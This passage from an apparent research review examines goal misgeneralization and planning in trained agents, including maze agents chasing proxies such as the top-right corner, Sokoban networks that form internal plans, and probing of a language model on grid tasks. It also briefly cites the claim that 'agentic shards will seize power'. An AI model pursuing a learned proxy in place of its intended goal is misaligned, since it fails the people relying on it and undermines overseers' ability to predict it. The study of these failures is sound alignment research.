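This suggests a test for the game-playing agent. An experimenter could teach it that an unfamiliar action wins a certain game, without rewarding it for acting on that information. If the agent has a general aim of winning, it should use the action immediately, but if it has only habits that used to lead to winning, it might ignore the action until using it had earned some reward.

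The defender conceded that his original argument had considered only agents that learn from the reward at the end of a run. He also said he would move towards shard theory if agents could easily learn, within a single run, to get better at things that training doesn't reward. Agents are under real pressure to handle many settings, but what those settings share might be a method, such as exploring and repeating whatever works, which an agent can learn without representing any outcome.

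### What habits would predict

If habits explain an agent's behaviour, what it pursues should vary with its surroundings, even when the same outcomes are available. Changing a familiar cue, such as the colour of a maze's walls, might change which object the agent goes to. A planner with one stored target would keep going to the same object, as long as it still recognised that object.

Two habits can also conflict. An agent might approach a coin, head for the end of the level when the coin leaves the screen, and approach the coin again when it reappears. A planner might also change course, for instance after finding a route blocked. A change of course therefore suggests habits rather than planning only when the agent has learned nothing relevant to its supposed goal.

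If an agent's habits are tied to situations, changing one habit should affect behavior only in the situations that trigger it. In the two-influence model, weakening the coin influence changes the agent's behavior only when a coin is visible. Retraining an agent in one setting should mostly preserve its responses in other settings, unless the same cues trigger them. Experiments that steer a maze-solving network by changing its internals can test this prediction directly.

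These predictions are harder to test in more capable agents. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses that a researcher called LawrenceC attributed to shard theory, including that "agentic shards will seize power". A shard that can plan might steer the agent away from situations that activate competing shards, and so gain increasing control. An agent that reasons in words could also write down an aim and consult it in every new situation, which might partly unify its behavior in the same way. Finding one dominant aim in a very capable agent would therefore not refute shard theory. Trying to change a stored target in a simple agent would be a clearer test.

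## Does training history predict what an agent pursues in new settings?

One defender of shard theory conceded that the theory rules out few values unless one knows an agent's reward history. In a small maze, the experimenter knows that history and can check how much it predicts.

An early guess was that training favours the simplest goal consistent with it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, based this guess on the argument that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings. It proposed experiments but reported none. A commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

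Brown and Young have since tested this question on 298 agents. Their mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which reaching the goal object earns 1 point and each step that doesn't reach it loses 0.1. Twelve agents each learned to reach one kind of object (a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue). Copies of these agents then trained for a second stage on a red or black object, which produced 96 two-stage agents. The other 190 agents had one or two stages of training in mazes that could also contain a decoy worth no points.

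### Choices that training did not constrain

After training, each agent ran 100 mazes for every pair of objects, and the experimenters recorded which object it reached first. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes for these tests, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. An agent trained with only one object at a time had earned no reward for preferring one object to another, so it could have wandered about or shown circular preferences, such as crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses.

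Most choices were more orderly than that. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent preferred in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent's two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

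This prediction is based on the agent's other choices rather than its training, so it shows only that the agent's choices follow a stable pattern for training to explain. The pattern need not be an elaborate ranking. An agent that went to crosses and ignored everything else would do well on this test, because most of its other pairs would be near-ties. The test mazes also looked like the training mazes apart from the objects, so an agent whose preferences changed with the layout or wall colour, as habits tied to situations might, could still have passed.

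### What the first stage leaves behind

On average, the two-stage agents still preferred features of their first goal after training on the second, so their most recent goal alone did not predict what they pursued. For example, one agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage. Agents whose goals had included more different features pursued more kinds of object.

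When both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature but hindered it from learning the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

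Blocking makes the order of training matter. When an agent is trained on two goals that share a feature, it tends to value the unshared feature of the first goal more than that of the second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

These results are evidence against the idea that a small network like this holds a single target that further training replaces. They fit the view that training builds up separate influences, but a planner could also store a list of values and add to it, and choices between objects can't distinguish these two explanations.

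### Predicting the choices from the training

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers called weights, one for each colour and shape. It then simulates how training would change them. Each feature also has a saliency, which determines how strongly training affects it. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of saliency times weight across its features.

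Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target, where the simulation stops. The target is finite because the simulated objective also includes a bonus for some randomness in the agent's choices. If *u* lists the saliencies of the goal's features, the weights after training are approximately

new weights = old weights + [(target − current value of the goal) / ‖*u*‖²] × *u*,

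where ‖*u*‖² is the sum of the squared saliencies. Geometrically, this is a projection. It makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the goal its target value.

Suppose that shapes have saliency 2, colours have saliency 1, all weights start at zero and the target is 5. For a red cross, *u* is (cross 2, red 1) and ‖*u*‖² is 4 + 1 = 5. The bracket is (5 − 0)/5 = 1, so training produces the weights cross 2 and red 1. A red cross is now worth 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, a black cross 4 and a red ring 1. When the agent reaches one of the last two, it chooses the cross with probability

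*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹) ≈ 0.95.

Further training on a black ring adds 2 to the weight for ring and 1 to the weight for black. It doesn't change the weights for cross and red, so the red cross is still worth 5. If the second goal is a red ring instead, the agent already values it at 1 because it is red. The bracketed term is then (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, so training adds 1.6 to the weight for ring and 0.8 to the weight for red.

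| Training | Red cross | Black cross | Red ring | Black ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 5.8 | 4 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 5 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4 |

The third row shows both strengthening and blocking. Red's contribution has risen from 1 to 1.8, while the ring shape contributes 3.2 instead of the 4 it would have contributed without the earlier training. This agent would prefer its old goal to its new one, and the last row shows the opposite preference when the training order is reversed.

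The full model also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to the agents' choices and used the same values for all 298 agents. The fitted target was about 1.4, so the full model predicts less lopsided choices than this example does.

They compared the model with versions that ignore part of the history. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies and are zero when the two match.

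| What the prediction uses | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| The last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| All stages in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices have an error of 0.092, and predicting from training history closes nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and that level. The error of the training-history model was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting. Again excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% or 79% of pairs, depending on how Brown and Young treated runs in which the agent reached neither object.

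Ignoring the order of the training stages barely raised the error in the first column. The second column is probably a fairer test of order, because the versions with and without order are identical for one-stage agents and neither was fitted to the two-stage agents. In that column, ignoring the order raised the error by 9%. Knowing everything an agent had trained on still mattered much more than knowing the order.

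The fitted saliencies behave like learning speeds, which supports the commenter's suspicion about what a network learns first. If two features both lead to the goal, the one that training affects more strongly gains more influence over later choices. But the experimenters had to estimate the saliencies from the behaviour of similar agents. They could not have predicted from a description of the training alone that crosses would matter more than diamonds.

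### Shape in one maze, colour in another

Brown and Young's agents generalised mainly by shape. The maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to reach a yellow line seemed to generalise by colour instead, since they usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

Part of the explanation is that the 2022 agents could hardly see the shapes. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object did appear, it covered only one to four pixels. Brown and Young drew every square of their mazes at 16 by 16 pixels, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring.

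Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a 5-by-5 maze in which both shapes were clear, and most of 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They suggest the reason is how computers encode colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward each way.

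In a maze with a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect a red line. If it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to pursue colour. A green line, however, looks exactly the same in that grid as the yellow line did in training, so the agent chooses it over the gem and appears to pursue shape.

The experiments partly support this account. On black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red. These preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem to the red line, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

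Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel of the image, where a yellow line looks the same, so the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half went for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

The conflict with Brown and Young's results is also smaller than it first appears, because "shape over colour" is only an average. In their fitted model, these are the strengths of the features that appeared in training goals:

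| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. A thin diagonal line may also be a weak shape cue, and yellow may be a strong colour cue because it appears in two grids. The two groups also used different networks. Nobody has varied the resolution, the colours and the network one at a time, so the difference is only partly explained.

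Chance also limits the prediction. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training mazes. Only one of them navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a randomly moving agent when both lines used a single colour grid. A description of the training procedure can at best predict how often such agents will appear. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed, so nobody can tell how much of their model's remaining error is due to chance.

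### Training on the levels with the most regret

If the outcome depends on pixels and seeds, a designer may prefer to change the training to reduce that dependence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Their method adds an adversary, a program that keeps selecting levels where the current policy has high regret. If a mouse always runs to the corner of the maze, the adversary selects mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

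Training a policy to minimize its worst-case regret, meaning the furthest it falls short of the best possible score in any level, would provably work if the training were ideal. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε falls short by at most ε in any level, and therefore by at most ε on average in any mix of levels. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and the proof covers only levels that the designers' program can produce.

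The experiments used three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which following the proxy reduces reward, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in the corner and keys worlds until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%. In the dish world, 1% was enough. The 2% that had largely corrected the CoinRun agents would have been too little in two of these worlds, so this share alone could not have predicted whether training would lead to the wrong goal.

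All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner world at a 1% share, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest version could also edit levels to make similar ones, and it calculated the best possible return exactly. It produced the intended behaviour in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

Designers can't usually calculate the best return, and estimating it from experience worked poorly in the keys world. The agent rarely got a high return by luck in levels with many keys and few chests, so the program underestimated the best return there, and therefore the regret. With these estimates, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

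The adversary also has to find levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. When training contained none, the method worked only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward has to be correct in these unusual levels too, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. With this method, designers don't have to guess the proxy, but they still need a program that can generate situations that expose it.

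### What past behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far someone who knows nothing about an agent's training can predict the agent by watching it for long enough. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will be best, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in training. The observer sees the circumstances, decisions and results, but not the model.

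In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common kinds, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps one of those two kinds, and B helps both. The system then chooses treatments for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Training never showed how the other three kinds would respond to A or B when their blood pressure is good.

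One possible model is that A helps none of these three kinds and B helps two. Treatment A would then help 20% of all patients and B 80%. Another is that A helps all three and B helps none, in which case A would help 80% and B 40%. Both models fit everything the observer saw in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, the observer compares the worst that one option could do with the best that the other could do. Let *z* be the new condition, such as good blood pressure. The observer can rule out A if

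P_B(success and *z*) > P_A(success and *z*) + 1 − P_A(*z*),

where the subscript gives the treatment under which the observer measured the probability. The term 1 − P_A(*z*) counts every case that training didn't show as a success for A. In the example the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so A remains possible. Now suppose that nine patients in ten had already had good blood pressure in training, and that B had helped seven of those nine and A two. A could then help at most three in ten, fewer than the seven that B is sure to help, and the observer could rule it out.

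Observing the agent in several environments tightens these limits. In the extreme case described earlier, where an agent chooses well under every possible shift of a certain kind, its choices determine its whole causal model. But if the observer and the agent know only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

So far the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent has learned a proxy, the observer also needs to know how closely the proxy matches the intended goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a system whose own measure of health agrees with the real one for at least 90% of healthy patients. From the system's point of view, B could be worse than A by up to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 if it had learned the intended goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the figure is 1,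 so the observations place no limit on how much worse B could be.

These limits apply to what past behaviour can prove about an agent, which is much less than what it makes likely, so they don't contradict Brown and Young's results. Bellot and colleagues' theorems allow every internal model that fits the observations, however strange. Brown and Young assume that similar networks learn the same features at similar speeds and that the values of features add up. These assumptions exclude most of the strange models, and the resulting predictions were usually right in their mazes.

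### Tests beyond small mazes

Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. Training each of Brown and Young's agents with many seeds would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance. Drawing the same objects at several resolutions and in mixed colours would test the explanations for the conflict over shape and colour. A third stage of training would show whether early aims persist and whether training order begins to matter more.

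It matters more whether the method works when nobody knows the relevant features in advance. Brown and Young built every object from one colour and one shape, so they knew what an agent could have learned to value. In CoinRun, the agent apparently learned to head in a particular direction, which a list of the coin's features would not include. In the keys game, the value of a key depends on how many chests are left, so adding up fixed values would fail.

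To test this fairly, researchers would fit the model to one group of agents in such a game, publish predictions for differently trained agents, and only then observe those agents. The same procedure would apply to robots and language models, which developers now also train in several stages. Accurate predictions for these systems would mean that developers can use training history to anticipate an unintended aim before anyone sees it in action. If researchers had to watch each new system choose before they could say which features mattered, its history would mostly help them explain failures afterwards.

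## Do trained networks plan towards outcomes?

A planner and a rule that steps towards its target behave differently when a dead end lies in the target's direction. Suppose we add two short walls to the parcel robot's training floor, along rows 4 and 6 from column 2 to column 4. With the main wall, they form a pocket that opens towards the robot. The wall-follower walks straight in, because the window lies that way, and stops at (4,5) with walls on three sides. The window planner avoids the pocket by first moving sideways to row 7, and still reaches the window in 16 moves.

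Dead ends are hard because a rough measure of progress, such as straight-line distance, makes the goal seem much closer than it is. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) notes the same difficulty for planning algorithms that use such an estimate to guide their simulated routes. A planner may therefore use much of its computation simulating routes into a dead end that the robot never enters.

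The test assumes that the planner has a correct map and searches far enough ahead. The dead end must also be new, since an agent could have learned to avoid a familiar one. Some simple procedures pass the test without comparing any routes. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post, describes a network that seems to mark squares with walls on three sides and then spread the mark back along the corridor until it meets a junction. Once it has filled every dead end, only the path to the target remains. This works because the mazes contain no loops, so a harder test would include a loop with a long and a short way round.

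### Reading a route from a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure, and it learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. But it does have a memory, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

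They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for such sequences they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a network's internal activity. Each layer of the network's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. If *g* is this list of numbers for one square, the probe gives each possible answer *k* the score

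score of *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*,

which means multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. With five possible answers, such a probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself.

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square

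For both, the answer can be up, down, left, right or never. It depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the board alone doesn't determine it.

The experimenters trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained probes of the same kind on the raw board for comparison. The probes that read the network's activity did far better, so the network must have computed something about its future moves that a linear probe can't get from the board. Probes on the raw board improved a great deal when they could also read the eight surrounding squares, but probes on the network's activity hardly improved, so the network apparently stores its prediction for each square at that square.

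Accurate predictions could still come from memory. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the project's web page, raises the possibility that the agent only looks up moves that worked before. To check, Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board and watched them change between passes through the network. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a short, impossible route and then a longer one, so the network had in effect tried the short route in its calculations before it moved the box.

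These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the agent revises a route. Bush and colleagues also measured an average over 1,000 runs in which they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over these passes, as one would expect if the network was still refining its plan. It isn't obvious why they would improve if the network was only looking up stored moves. Pausing also began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage of training when the probes began to predict well.

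### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the decoded routes affected behaviour, the experimenters changed them. They added the probe's own weights for an answer *k* to the network's activity at a square. This raises the score of that answer by the sum of the squared weights, since

*w*ₖ · (*g* + *w*ₖ) = *w*ₖ · *g* + ‖*w*ₖ‖².

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and one direction onto the start of the long route. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. Each type had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of 25 designs. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels where the edit succeeded, with edits of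 similar size in random directions for comparison.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between directions. Some presumably disturbed the short route enough that the agent avoided it. Still, the gap is large at every layer for the agent's path, and at the last layer for the box's path.

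The edits specified only the beginning of the long route, and the agent had to fill in the rest. This is good evidence that the stored route guides the agent and that the network can complete a route the agent would not otherwise have taken. But the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still had to reach the same targets.

### How the routes grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in another Sokoban network of the same design. They could read the network's plan by inspecting its memory, without probes. The memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and they found that 59 of these represent paths. For instance, a high number in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right.

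To check this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, as they had claimed, although the other channels matter a little.

The network builds a route in these steps:

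1. It activates the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend each piece of path by a square at a time. In a "right" channel they pass activity on to the next square to the right, which is where the box would be after the push. Separate connections extend paths backwards from targets, and weaker ones allow a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same connections carry these values back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
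4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the experimenters removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active.

Such a network can pass the dead-end test because of step 3, which resembles the dead-end filling described in the forum post. A rule that steps towards its target uses only the direction a path points, while step 3 also uses where the path leads. The connections also work outside the training conditions. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the experimenters strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connection in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

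They also criticise the earlier probes for giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. When they tried to change a network's action by editing the paths it planned for boxes, they succeeded in 86.3% of cases using their own channels and 82.5% using probes. The rates were lower for the agent's path, at 53.2% and 20.7%, partly because that path has no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

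Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it runs its own search. They treat the activity in the path channels as a learned estimate of value, because it is positive along routes to targets and negative along routes blocked by obstacles. The network forms possible courses of action and rejects them based on where they lead, so it plans in the ordinary sense.

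It is less clear that the network scores its plans against an objective, which the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires. In training it lost 0.1 points for every step, but its path channels don't record the length of a route. It tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it usually follows the first route to connect. Experimenters used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The aim of bringing boxes to targets may also lie largely in the fixed weights that start a path at every target, so it may not be stored as an item that could be swapped for another.

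Neither Sokoban network had learned a wrong goal in these experiments. The experiments show that ordinary reward training can produce a planner, at least when the network repeats its computation before each move and a careless move can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

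### The mouse and the edited cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of a network that did learn a wrong goal. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, supervised the work. The researchers examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

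The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. Always predicting "cheese" would therefore have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The three were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese.

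The straight-line distance from the dividing square mattered even after the researchers had allowed for the number of steps. A mouse that cared only about collecting the reward soon should ignore this distance, because it can't walk through walls and sees the whole maze at once. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's online account, reports that the researchers had predicted the effect from shard theory before they looked. The effect supports the view that the mouse acts on habits triggered by nearby cues. A planner with a limited network might show a similar effect, though, if it worked out routes less reliably between places far apart in the picture.

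Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked through them by eye and found 11 in which the location of the high values matched the cheese's position in the maze. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze, and checked whether the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

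In one edit, the researchers changed just one number out of 32,768, setting a value in one of the 11 channels to 5.5 at the point corresponding to a given square of the maze. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went towards that square. The edit was less effective the further the square lay from the mouse's usual path to the top right.

To measure this they took the cheese away and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk directly to each square after an edit. For a route of *n* steps with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

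(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

which is a kind of average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes the mean score was 0.647 with the edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. That is less control than it may seem. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong or wasted move only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive less directly. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

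They also tried a second kind of edit. They recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

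### A target, a belief or a set of habits

Someone who thinks of a goal as an internal mechanism can point out that the mouse did more than turn towards the edited square. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square, and that route can start by leading away from it. When the edit worked, the rest of the network guided the mouse through the corridors to the edited square, even though there was no food there. This is roughly what one would expect after changing a planner's target.

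But the 11 channels may only record where the cheese is. Editing them would then make the network act as if an empty square had cheese, without changing what it pursues. The subtraction results fit this reading. Subtracting the difference recorded in one maze also worked in other mazes if the cheese was in about the same place, and it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

The habit view explains more of the failures. The cheese's influence depended on where it was and competed with a pull towards the corner. If the network stored a single target, that target should be as easy to move to the bottom left as to the top right, unless the network navigates less well in the bottom left. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals and represents them redundantly. In their online account, they add that even "cheese plus corner" is too simple. They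 had expected those two goals and at first dismissed behaviour that fitted neither as an exception.

*localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later student project on the same network, looked at the last layer of this kind. Many of its channels seem to mean directions such as "go up" or "go right". They indicated the way to the cheese when it was in its usual region, but often the way to the top right when it was elsewhere.

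A list of reflexes doesn't fit the evidence well either, since editing one number would not redirect reflexes through an unfamiliar maze. A few competing influences fit it better, and at least one of them takes a location as its input. How the network then finds its way is still unknown. It might compare routes or fill in dead ends, and both methods produce the same path in mazes without loops.

### A wall the network valued and the agent ignored

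A network can also store something that looks like a goal and act against it. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have two outputs, an actor that gives the probability of each action and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate as the baseline for evaluating each action, but after training only the actor's output determines what the agent does.

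In 950 images from different parts of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest where the agent touched the wall at the end of the level, which the coin had always been next to in training. Someone looking only at the critic's estimates would have inferred that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

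The experimenters then made this wall permeable. An agent that acted on the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, so the critic's estimates did not control its actions. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, the activity that resembles a value estimate is in the path channels, and editing those channels changes the moves.

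This shows that finding an estimate of value in a network, or decoding one with a probe, is not enough to identify what the network pursues. The experimenter also has to show that behaviour depends on that estimate. The actor may still have a target of its own, because a planner with the goal of getting as far right as possible would also have walked through the wall.

### A language model on a grid

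Language models make the problem harder, because they are much larger and receive their task in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of a whole grid, showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model reasoned in words and then chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and wall density ranged from 0 (an open floor) to 1 (a maze without loops).

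Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But on grids without a door, it still picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. It rarely made a wrong move on those grids, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would be a habit from training that the instructions did not fully suppress.

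To see what the model represented, the researchers recorded its internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They then trained a small neural network to predict from this activity what was on each square. It was right for roughly 70% of squares overall, and for 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, but the decoded walls were imprecise. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

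Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves made sense on the map decoded from the model. They computed the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map, and compared both with the model's moves. All figures are percentages.

| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
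|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average, 82.5% of all moves fitted the decoded map, as did 57.9% of the wrong moves. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87%. Also, on an open grid two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often fit a slightly wrong map by chance.

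A rule that always steps towards the goal would also get a perfect score on open floors, so the model's perfect score there is not evidence of planning. The mazes at the bottom of the table do test for planning, because every wrong turn in them leads into a dead end. The model did worst in these mazes, and its errors in them were the least likely to fit the map decoded from it.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves together. They got the first move right in 66.5% of cases after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, though the absolute difference was small. The first five moves were all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Guessing each move at random would get five right in 0.1% of cases, but routes on a grid often repeat the same move, so a guesser who knew that would do better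 without decoding any plan.

The decoded information also didn't clearly control behaviour. The experimenters replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This had no effect when they replaced the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is close to giving it a different grid, so this result doesn't isolate a target.

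Even a perfect map would not establish that the model has a goal, for the same reason that the theorems on world models don't. The prompt marks the goal square, so a model that only understood the prompt would also represent where that square is. The model reasons in words before each move, so it may also do part of its planning in the text it writes, and a single reading of its internal activity would miss that part.

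### Changing the end and watching the means

To settle the question, an experimenter would have to change a target inside a trained network and see the agent find a new way to reach it, as in the imagined edit to the window planner. None of these studies did quite that. The Sokoban edits changed the means but not the target. The maze edits changed where the mouse went, but they may have done so only by changing the network's representation of where the cheese was.

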